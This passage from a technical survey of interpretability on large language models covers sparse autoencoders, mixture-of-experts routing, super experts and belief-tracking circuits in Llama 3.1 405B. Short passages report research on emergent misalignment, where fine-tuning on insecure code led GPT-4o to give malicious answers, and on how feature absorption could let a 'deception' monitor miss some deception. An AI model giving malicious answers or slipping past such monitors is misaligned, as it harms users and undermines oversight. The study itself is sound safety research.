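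Arditi's SAEs have searchable features but apparently no published findings, so their value for understanding gpt-oss is still untested. His earlier work on smaller models shows one way to test it. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* gives a model ethical questions with two possible answers, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet containing $500. It then steers the model with one feature at several strengths and measures how much the probability of the bad answer changes. This scores each feature by its effect on behaviour, independent of its label.

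In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's public list had no SAE for gpt-oss-120b, the model from the background section. The largest model with an SAE release on the list was Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia also hosts methods other than SAEs, and its list included the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash but named no SAE release for it.

Goodfire trained the 70B Llama dictionary on layer 50. It uses 121 features per token on average, compared with 91 for Goodfire's dictionary for layer 19 of the 8B model. This may mean the larger model represents more information per token, but Goodfire could also have tuned the two SAEs differently. Neither Neuronpedia nor Goodfire lists an SAE for any Llama 4 model, so these two are the closest thing to one.

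### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba has released by far the most complete set of dictionaries. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with two dictionaries per layer, 544 in all. The largest model covered is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. The largest dense model has 27 billion. Each dictionary has between 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active for each token. Alibaba Cloud says the dictionaries were trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data. The set does not include Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen3 model, which has nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest model covered.

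Others have filled some gaps, but only for small and medium-sized models. Alibaba trained its SAEs on the base version of six of the seven models, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. These were trained on public text and also cover attention and feed-forward outputs. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a community release, covers all 64 layers of a newer 27-billion-parameter model, with 110 million tokens of code used for each layer.

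The Qwen team also tested whether its features are useful, for example in a classifier for toxic text. For each feature, the team computed the difference

Δ = share of toxic texts in which it is active − share of clean texts in which it is active

and selected the features with the largest Δ, using 2,000 texts of each kind. The classifier calls a new text toxic if any selected feature is active anywhere in it. On 1,000 English texts, half of them toxic, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of alarms that are correct, and calling every text toxic would score 0.67.

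Features selected on English also worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Transfer was better and more consistent in the 8B model than in the 1.7B model. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance. The team argues that this makes SAE features more practical than a trained classifier, but does not make the obvious comparison with a linear probe trained on the same examples.

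In a second test, the team tried to stop the models from switching languages mid-answer. Averaged over many answers, the activity of the Chinese-language feature rises over several tokens before the model switches to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching rarer, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect. The team then added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises high activity of the unwanted language's feature. The table shows the percentage of answers with a switch after fine-tuning with and without the penalty, on the larger of two datasets.

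| Unwanted language | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | Qwen3-1.7B, with penalty | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Russian | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Korean | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

This is good evidence that the features influence the behaviour their labels describe. But the benefit was smaller in the larger model for all three languages, and this also held on the smaller dataset. For Chinese in the 8B model, another penalty method reduced the rate to 0.70%, almost as low. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gap between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters is much wider than the one tested here.

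In a third experiment, the team looked for features that grow stronger when a model is stuck repeating itself. Suppressing these features reduced the repetition, and amplifying them caused it. Labelling them "endless repetition" would be misleading, because they represent repetition in general. They were also highly active when a user asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a question, or when it copied out multiple-choice answers. The team therefore used the features to generate bad examples for reinforcement learning instead of penalising them. This reduced repetition faster and further than ordinary reinforcement learning in three models, the largest of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B.

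### The objections, and whether size makes them worse

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different features. When they do, a feature is partly a product of the SAE, not just part of the model. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of SAEs, and similar doubts date from the method's first use on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that accuracy declined smoothly as sparsity increased, with no break to indicate how many features there naturally are. The paper presents this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

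More training data doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE can do well on the standard tests without reproducible features. The table shows the paper's scores for one type of SAE. The first three rows use random samples of the data, and the last is the full-data baseline.

| Training tokens | Active features (L0) | Loss recovered | Labelling score | Absorption |
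|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 352 | 0.945 | 0.692 | 11% |
| 25 million | 331 | 0.961 | 0.717 | 14% |
| 50 million | 316 | 0.961 | 0.736 | 14% |
| 500 million | 268 | 0.961 | 0.783 | 22% |

Loss recovered stops improving at 25 million tokens, but the dictionary keeps changing long afterwards. Stopping there would give a noticeably different set of features than training for longer.

The last column concerns another objection, absorption. Suppose a model represents Paris as the sum of a general "city" direction and a specific "Paris" direction. An SAE can use one active feature instead of two by learning a feature that points along the sum. The "city" feature then doesn't activate on Paris, though it does on most other cities. It is still labelled "city", and its top examples don't show the exception. In the table, absorption doubles while the labelling score improves, so features that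 are easier to describe may also have more hidden exceptions. Part of the increase may come from the falling number of active features, since training favours merging features more strongly when fewer can be active.

Such gaps are serious for a safety monitor, because a "deception" feature could miss the kinds of deception that have their own features. The Qwen team's toxicity classifier partly guards against this by flagging text if any of several features is active.

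The most practical objection is that simpler methods often work better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on many datasets, and the SAEs did poorly. On AxBench, a benchmark whose dictionaries Neuronpedia hosts, even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. In the best example of a discovery made with SAEs, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared SAE features before and after such fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. Nobody would have known to train a probe for that in advance. This reply also greatly weakens the instability objection.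 If researchers use an SAE to find candidates and then test them by steering, it matters little that another SAE would have offered different ones, though it still matters for claims that a model lacks some feature or has a certain number of them.

Many studies of reasoning models look for features that are more active in reasoning text than in other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that such features may respond only to words typical of reasoning. R1's backtracking feature, for instance, might be a feature for "Wait". A simple test would be to insert the word into a text without any reasoning and check whether the feature becomes active.

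Training feature dictionaries clearly takes more resources as models grow. According to Goodfire, its dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking needed far more training tokens than one for a small model, because larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions. Larger models presumably need larger dictionaries too. Alibaba's widest dictionaries have 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The same ratio for R1 would mean about 459,000 features and 6.6 billion SAE weights for a single layer, which is all Goodfire covered. Covering every layer, as Alibaba does for its models, would take 61 times as many weights.

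Absorption may well get worse too, because finer distinctions give an SAE more specific features that can fire in place of general ones, but nobody appears to have measured it on a model of R1's size. In Alibaba's suite, extreme activations show no sign of increasing with model size and were most common in two of the smaller models.

Whether instability grows is unknown, but finding out would take fairly little compute, since training a second SAE adds little once the activations are on disk. Goodfire's release allows a rough test without running R1. If both of its SAEs do read layer 37, anyone can compare their decoder directions and count how many features in the mathematics dictionary have a close match in the general one. The two SAEs were trained on different data, so a missing match could reflect either the data or chance, but a high rate of matches would be encouraging.

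## Experts and routing in large mixture-of-experts models

Researchers need billions of tokens to train a feature dictionary for a large model, but a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is already divided into thousands of experts. If every expert had a recognisable function, a researcher could learn a lot about the model just by recording which experts ran for each token.

### A record of every choice

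He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, give the standard rule for the weights on the experts' outputs. If sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, and T is the set of the K experts with the highest scores, then

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all j in T), if expert i is in T

gᵢ = 0, if it is not

With K = 2 and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use a sigmoid instead of exp, but they also give every unchosen expert a weight of exactly zero.

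Because of these zeros, a token's route through the model is a short list of whole numbers. In a model with 61 layers and 8 active experts per layer, the list has 488 entries. Each fits in two bytes, so the route takes 976 bytes. The residual stream at the same layers, with 7,168 two-byte numbers per layer, takes 874,496 bytes, or 896 times as much. For a recording of 3 billion tokens like Goodfire's, the routes through all the layers would fill 2.9 TB, compared with 43 TB for the activations of one layer.

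The list leaves out how much each expert contributed. A chosen expert can still output a vector close to zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They therefore measure an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. Computing this length requires running the expert, but storing it adds only one number.

The route also reflects only a small part of the activation. A router usually computes its scores by multiplying the activation by a matrix with one row per expert. Kimi K2 has 384 experts, so the scores can depend on at most 384 of the activation's 7,168 dimensions. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) use this to split each activation into a part that can affect the router's choice and a part that can't. In the middle layers of the six models they tested, information about the language, the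 exact token and its position was mostly in the part that has no effect.

### Topics, words or narrow operations

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. For OLMoE, a small open MoE model, and DeepSeek's early MoE models, the developers described experts for broad topics such as code or biology. Studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing mostly followed particular words and grammatical patterns.

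Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested this on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on two Mixtral models. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in others it has different meanings. They asked each model to define the word in context, counted how many experts the two runs had in common at each layer, and corrected for chance:

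score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

Two random sets of 8 experts chosen from 256 share 0.25 experts on average. If two R1 runs share five experts in a layer, the score is (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.61.

In all three models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, especially in the middle layers. Since both sentences always contain the same word, routing can't depend on the word alone. But sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about the same subject, so either meaning or topic could explain the higher overlap.

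The same paper claims that R1's experts specialise in kinds of reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on 200,000 activations from layer 7, recorded while R1 worked on a simulated science task. Training used each activation about 600 times, so the SAE may have memorised much of this small sample. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", and the router often sent these tokens to the same few experts, including 81, 89 and 138. But these three experts also often ran on words like "reactor" and "microscope", so they may just be the experts that R1 uses most for this kind of text.

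Herbst and colleagues argue that experts carry out narrow operations, rather than specialising in topics or detecting words. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. Another completes the names of chemicals, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The team labelled each expert much as researchers label SAE features, using the 20 passages in which it was most active and the tokens its output made more likely. They then tested whether each label could be used to tell 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were active. They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

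They also wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts to check the labels. An expert labeled as completing idioms, for example, should help to predict "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. This test is easy to pass, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any of them with a positive contribution is in the top eight. The controls are more convincing, because the router didn't choose the expert in 80% of cases when the sentences were written for other experts.

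A further argument for narrow roles is less persuasive because it relies on a score that tends to rise when words are divided into finer categories, even if the experts' roles are fairly broad. The team sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into as few as 10 and as many as 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

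### Whether the expert is the right unit

Even a good label may describe only an expert's most typical use. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a combination of several SAE features can explain when an expert runs, but that no single concept can. The method finds the features that best predict when a router will choose an expert, then has a language model describe them together. Because it requires an SAE, it saves much less work than labeling experts directly.

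Ye and colleagues define a token's path as the sequence of top-ranked experts it passes through over several layers. They grouped 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish by their paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

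Some of this coherence is unavoidable. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers, so tokens that follow exactly the same path are likely to be similar in some way. In the team's comparison, at least 95% of groups were interpretable whether they were based on the part of the activation that the router uses, the part it doesn't use, or the whole. But the groups based on the part the router uses were more varied. Ten tokens from one of these groups included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the unused part. Routing therefore does seem to group different words by their function.

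Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, look at smaller units, the neurons inside each expert. A neuron here is one number in the expert's intermediate vector. For each neuron, they computed

importance = √(sum over tokens of (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

where p is the expert's routing weight for the token, a is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. They did this for nine groups of text that covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group.

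Across six models, two samples from the same group had 58–74% of their selected neurons in common, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups and about 6% for random selection. The overlap depended on format as well as subject. Multiple-choice questions and free-form answers on the same subject had only about 35% in common.

Most experts contained important neurons for several kinds of text, but in uneven proportions. For a given kind of text, between 13% and 23% of experts held a disproportionate share of the important neurons, and the routers sent that text to these experts more often. This partly reconciles the rival views. An expert can be used disproportionately for medical text without being a "medicine expert", and a label based on its 20 strongest passages will make it look more specialised than it is.

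### Model size or number of experts

Olson and colleagues first chose a title claiming that specialisation appears with scale, then changed it to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. In their data, the gap in overlap between same-meaning and different-meaning pairs grew with model size. But R1 also differs from the Mixtral models in having 256 routed experts per layer rather than 8, different training data, and reasoning training. With only three models from two developers, nobody can tell which of these differences matters. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section.

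Herbst and colleagues trained probes for 58 concepts on single neurons and small groups of neurons in 12 models. In MoE models one neuron was often enough to recognise a concept, while dense models usually needed many. They attribute this effect to sparse routing, in which only a small share of experts runs for each token. The effect was weaker in Mixtral 8x7B, which runs 25% of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 6%. The probes also did better on OLMoE than on the dense OLMo-7B, although the dense model uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

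However, the method favors MoE models. It takes the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward layers. Each expert's probe also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

The largest MoE model in their reported comparisons is Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, and the largest whose experts they labelled is Qwen3-30B-A3B. DeepSeek-V3 was too large for their hardware. They expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is similarly sparse, but DeepSeek-V3 runs only 3% of its routed experts for each token, compared with 6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2% for Kimi K2.

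In models of up to 35 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues measured how many percentage points more of a group's own text than of other text went to the experts rich in that group's neurons. The difference was 4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 routed experts per layer, 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128, and 19 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256, so it did not rise steadily with the number of experts. Ye and colleagues studied six models with up to 106 billion parameters, but they report a shared pattern and no trend with size.

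Sparser routing is therefore a plausible cause of specialisation, and toy-model experiments that Herbst and colleagues cite also support this explanation. A proper test would be to train several models on the same data, varying only the number of experts.

### Removing and replacing experts

Researchers can test whether a model depends on an expert by removing it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested whether routing statistics, such as how often an expert runs, predict how much damage its removal does. They barely predicted it, with an effect no larger than about 0.23 standard deviations in any of 60 combinations of statistic and layer. The only reliable signal came from OLMoE's last MoE layer, where removing an expert moved the residual stream about 40 times as far as in the early layers.

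Developers nevertheless use such statistics to decide which experts to delete when they shrink a model, and this often works. According to the same paper, that is because the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice would do. Zhou and colleagues also found a lot of redundancy. They deleted a quarter of the neurons, chosen by importance, in each of their six models, and the models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. But removing the neurons most important for one kind of text showed that the model did rely on them.

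A single expert can strongly affect how a model completes a particular sentence. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that switching off one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the completion of "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The models in this paper use a special form of routing, so ordinary MoE models may respond differently.

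*What Gets Activated* (2026) changes an expert's routing score by 1, instead of removing the expert, and measures how much the model's predictions change. The aim is to find "driver" experts, which have a large influence on the output. These are not necessarily the experts that prefer a particular topic.

None of these interventions was tested on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. At that size, the clearest causal evidence is about a few experts with no obvious topic.

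### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts produce extremely large outputs, and that models break down without these experts. They call an expert a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output value is both in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the overall maximum. Massive activations are values in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others.

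The table shows average benchmark scores with all experts in place, after Su and colleagues removed the super experts, and after they instead removed the same number of random experts. They tested R1 and the thinking mode of Qwen3 on mathematics, science and programming. They used easier tests for the other three rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Super experts | Original | Without super experts | Without random experts |
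|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 3 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, non-thinking | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |

R1 solved 98% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark before the removal and 4% afterwards, when it repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so testing next-word prediction alone would have greatly understated the damage.

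Five of R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which run for every token, while a routed expert runs for about 3% of tokens on average. Ten random experts would mostly be routed, so a fairer control would also remove five other shared experts, to measure how much of the collapse comes from losing any shared experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts, so the phenomenon doesn't depend on them.

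The explanation involves attention sinks, like those Goodfire found in R1. Attention weights must add up to one, so an attention head with nothing useful to do still has to put its weight somewhere. It can put most of it on a token that contributes almost nothing, often the first in the text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this happens as follows:

1. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token.
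2. One super expert in each of three early layers adds a huge value to that token's residual stream.
3. Later layers normalise the stream, which shrinks everything else in it, so the token's contribution to attention becomes small.
4. The token still matches what later tokens look for, and it attracts most of their attention.

When the team removed the three super experts, the massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90%. Deleting just three weights, one in each super expert, caused the same repetitive output. These weights all write to the same dimension of the residual stream. Researchers had earlier found such "super weights" in dense models, and the team also found four in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The mechanism therefore occurs in both dense and MoE models, although the three-weight test doesn't extend to R1.

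Large outputs alone don't make an expert important. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce extreme values, but removing three of them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. The same experts were super experts for English, Chinese, mathematics and code inputs, and they remained so after post-training in the three models where this was tested.

The effect may be weaker or absent in models with a different design. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), gpt-oss has a learned term that absorbs spare attention weight without a sink token. The developers of LongCat-Flash penalised sinks and massive activations during training. Researchers have to look for super experts again in each new model, which takes only one pass over a sample of text.

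### When a patch changes the route

After an activation patch in a dense model, all later layers apply the same weights as before. In an MoE model, the patch may change which experts later routers choose, and therefore which weights the model applies. A patch at layer 20 of Kimi K2 can affect 328 expert choices for the patched token, and through attention it can also change the experts chosen for later tokens.

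A patch can change a token's routing in later layers even if it doesn't affect routing in the current layer. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the activation with no effect on the current layer's routing predicted the next layer's top expert with 65–75% accuracy, compared with only about 35% for the part that does affect it. Restricting a patch to the part with no effect would therefore keep the route fixed for one layer at most.

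To measure how much rerouting matters, let m(h, r) be the model's answer score when the activation is h and the later layers use the experts in the list r. The patched run has activation h′ and route r′. The total effect splits into two parts:

m(h′, r′) − m(h, r) = [m(h′, r) − m(h, r)] + [m(h′, r′) − m(h′, r)]

The first bracket is the effect with the original experts, and the second is the extra effect of the new route. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives the general definition of the second kind of effect, the natural indirect effect. For example, let m be the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Suppose m is −4 in the original run, +3 after the patch, and +1 if the patched run must use the original experts. The total effect is then 7, of which 5 comes from the same experts receiving a different activation and 2 comes from rerouting.

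The middle measurement requires the researcher to save the route from the original run and force the model to follow it. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses this kind of control in three layers of a model. It replaces one active expert with an inactive one, recomputes the weights in the usual way, and leaves routing in the other layers free to change unless an experiment fixes it too. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses a narrower test that recomputes a single router's choice without passing the change on. This test shows what the router responds to but can't show the effect on the answer.

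Forced routes also have a drawback, because experts then receive activations that the router would never have sent them. If the two versions of a patch give very different results, neither is obviously right, and a study should report both.

Swapping the output of a single expert is harder still. In a dense model, every component runs on every token, so there is always a matching activation in the other run, but an expert that runs on "Colosseum" may not run on "Eiffel Tower". Researchers can instead swap the whole layer's output or force the expert to run in both cases. There is also more than one way to remove an expert. Su and colleagues skip the expert when the router selects it, but researchers could also let the ninth-ranked expert take its place, which would test whether the model has a substitute.

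Steering has the same problem, since adding a vector changes the input to later routers. As the steering strength increases, an unchosen expert can outrank a chosen one and replace it, which makes the layer's output jump. If all eight chosen experts have similar weights, one swap replaces about an eighth of the routed output. Rerouting might help explain why R1 returned to its original behaviour under strong steering. Recording R1's routes at each steering strength would show whether they change at the strength where its behaviour reverts.

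## Re-testing earlier findings on Llama 3.1 405B and other very large models

Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so a patch can't reroute its tokens to different experts. It also has similar versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which makes it a good model for checking whether causal findings hold at a larger size. The fullest causal study that includes it seems to be *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which is about how a model works out what a character in a story believes.

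### Four strengths of replication

A finding can replicate in a weak or a strong sense. This scale has four strengths:

1. **Behaviour.** The large model gives the same kind of answers as the small one.
2. **Information.** A probe can read the same property from the large model's activations, including on new examples.
3. **Effect.** The same intervention changes the large model's answer in the same way, at a comparable relative depth. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 40 of an 80-layer model corresponds to layer 63 of Llama 3.1 405B's 126.
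4. **Algorithm.** The large model goes through the same steps, and the same kinds of component, such as attention heads, carry them out.

Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, so matching behaviour is weak evidence about what happens inside. Finding the same effect in two networks does not establish that they use the same algorithm either. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites advice from Heimersheim and Nanda to treat a patching result as evidence that an activation contributes under one particular setup. A different pair of prompts, or a different measure of the answer, can give a different result.

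Few studies of large models test which algorithm the model uses, partly because doing so takes a lot of computation. According to Barez and colleagues, tracing a full circuit in a frontier model can take more than is practical.

### How Llama keeps track of beliefs

In a short story in the style of the study, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The correct answer is "coffee". If the question were what Bob believes the cup contains, it would be "unknown", because under the instructions characters know only what they did or could see.

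Prakash and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B solves this with something like looking up an entry in an index, which they call a lookback. A model could instead attach the word "coffee" to Carla as it reads and carry the word forward to the answer.

A lookback uses the ordinary machinery of attention. At the current token, an attention head computes a query q from the residual stream. It also computes a key k for each earlier token, and gives that token a weight proportional to

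exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the query. The head copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In a lookback, the model has stored the same piece of reference information in two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that content. The two copies produce a matching key and query, so the head finds the right token and fetches the content.

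The reference information here is an ordering ID, which marks something as the first or second of its kind. For the story about Bob and Carla, the proposed algorithm goes as follows:

1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as first, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second.
2. It copies the IDs of each character and object to the token for their drink. The "coffee" token now holds "second character, second object" as an address, and "second drink" as content.
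3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model fetches "second drink".
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It leads back to the "coffee" token, and this time the model fetches the word.

Earlier work on smaller models had found parts of this. Prakash and colleagues report that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui located ordering IDs in a small set of directions in the activations, and that editing those directions could change which object a model linked to which property.

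### The test for each step

The researchers tested each step by activation patching at every layer, using 80 pairs of stories. They counted how often the patched model gave the answer the proposed algorithm predicts.

The most convincing test concerns the last two steps. In a second story, Carla first fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. Asked the same question, the model answers "tea", which is now the first drink. The researchers copy the activation at the final colon from this run into the run on the original story. If the activation already contains the word, the patched model should answer "tea". If it contains only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

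In Llama 3 70B, patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", an answer the model would never have given if it simply carried the word "coffee" forward. Patches after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases, so the true rate is probably above 96%.

The table lists the four main tests. The 405B layers in the last column are predicted, not measured. They are the 70B model's layers multiplied by 126/80, which assumes that each effect occurs at the same relative depth in both models.

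| What the researchers swapped | Predicted change | Layers in the 70B model | Same relative depth in the 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story, with the drinks held fixed | coffee → beer | 20–34 | 32–54 |
| The two drinks, with versions from a story told in reverse order | coffee → beer | 33–38 | 52–60 |
| The final colon, before the model has fetched the word | coffee → beer | 34–52 | 54–82 |
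| The final colon, after the model has fetched the word | coffee → tea | after 56 | after 88 |

In the second test, the token "beer" receives the activation of "beer" from the reversed story. The word stays the same and only its ordering information changes, so the change in the answer must come from that information or something closely tied to it.

The first test has a control. Swapping the characters and objects changes both the address and the pointer, so the two should still match and the answer should stay the same. The answer should change only if the researchers hold the drink tokens fixed, which keeps the old address. The swap did change the answer when they held these tokens fixed, and it had a low success rate when they did not.

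Further tests add a sentence saying that one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback lets the observer's beliefs include what the other character did. Patching only the added sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink at layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between a new address and an old pointer, or between an old address and a new pointer.

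This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result. A similar gap could appear if the information moved from one sentence to the next over several layers, because a patch on either side would capture only part of it. The researchers also acknowledge that stories with two characters aren't enough to determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

### What they repeated on the 405B model

Prakash and colleagues mainly studied the 70B model. They then repeated the patching experiments on Llama 3.1 405B through NDIF, using 80 samples per experiment and 8-bit weights. They did the same on Qwen2.5-14B.

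They chose these models because all three could do the task. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs of 100 questions, with Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | No information about who can see whom | With this information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.3% | 97.0% |

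The behaviour replicates at 405 billion parameters, although the largest model is not the best at both versions of the task. The smallest Llama often fails, so researchers who studied only that model would have had little to explain.

The researchers conclude from the patching experiments that the 405B model uses the same mechanism as the 70B model. They list success rates and layer ranges for the 70B model, but only show curves over the layers for the 405B model. Comparing relative depth directly would have made the case stronger by showing whether the effects fall near the layers in the last column above.

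They did not repeat everything. On the 70B model, they had also narrowed each effect down to a few directions in the activation. If h is the original activation, h′ the one from the other story and P a projection onto the chosen directions, the patched activation is

P h′ + (I − P) h

This replaces only the part of the activation that lies along those directions. It is a much stricter test than swapping all 16,384 numbers of the 405B model's residual stream, which also carries over anything else that differs between the two stories. The researchers did not run it on the 405B model because of the computation needed to find the directions, which takes a round of training with backward passes.

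The analysis of attention heads also covers only the 70B model. It found that heads in later layers tend to read from the directions that hold the pointer, but it only compared weight matrices and did not test what happens when heads are switched off.

On the scale above, the 405B result counts as a replication of the effect. It also supports part of the algorithm, because the tests cover each proposed step separately. The result doesn't reach the highest level on the scale because nobody has shown which components carry out those steps in the 405B model.

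For all three models, the researchers used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The stories also follow four templates in which the first drink is always in nearly the same place, so an ordering ID is hard to distinguish from a record of the token's position. A partial check on BigToM, a more varied set of stories, covered only the 70B model. It gave similar results at similar layers, which makes position a less likely explanation.

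On BigToM, the 70B model seemed to use the same kind of pointer as in the other set of stories, but stored it in clearly different directions. If directions can differ between two datasets within one model, a researcher should not expect them to match closely between two models.

The increase from 70 to 405 billion parameters is also less than sixfold. Including Qwen2.5-14B widens the range to 29-fold and adds a second model family, but all three models are dense. The study therefore does not show whether lookbacks occur in a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2.

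### Why a successful probe is weaker evidence

If a researcher had instead trained a probe to predict the answer from the activation at the final colon, the probe would have succeeded after layer 56 in the 70B model. It would have succeeded equally well in a model that carried the word "coffee" forward from the start, so it could not have shown which of the two algorithms a model used. A patch at layer 40 does distinguish them, because one model then answers "beer" and the other "tea".

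Prakash and colleagues cite Zhu, Zhang and Wang, who used simple probes to read different characters' beliefs from models' internal representations, then changed the models' performance by intervening on those representations. The intervention makes this stronger evidence than probing alone, but it doesn't identify the steps by which a model arrives at a belief.

Linear probes overfit more easily on wide models. The 405B model's vectors each contain 16,384 numbers, so a linear probe with a constant term can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 16,385 of them, unless the vectors line up in some special way. A probe trained on 2,000 sentences could therefore fit random labels perfectly. Accuracy on new sentences is a better measure, but it may still come from something merely correlated with the property. A probe for false statements, for instance, might respond to unusual combinations of words.

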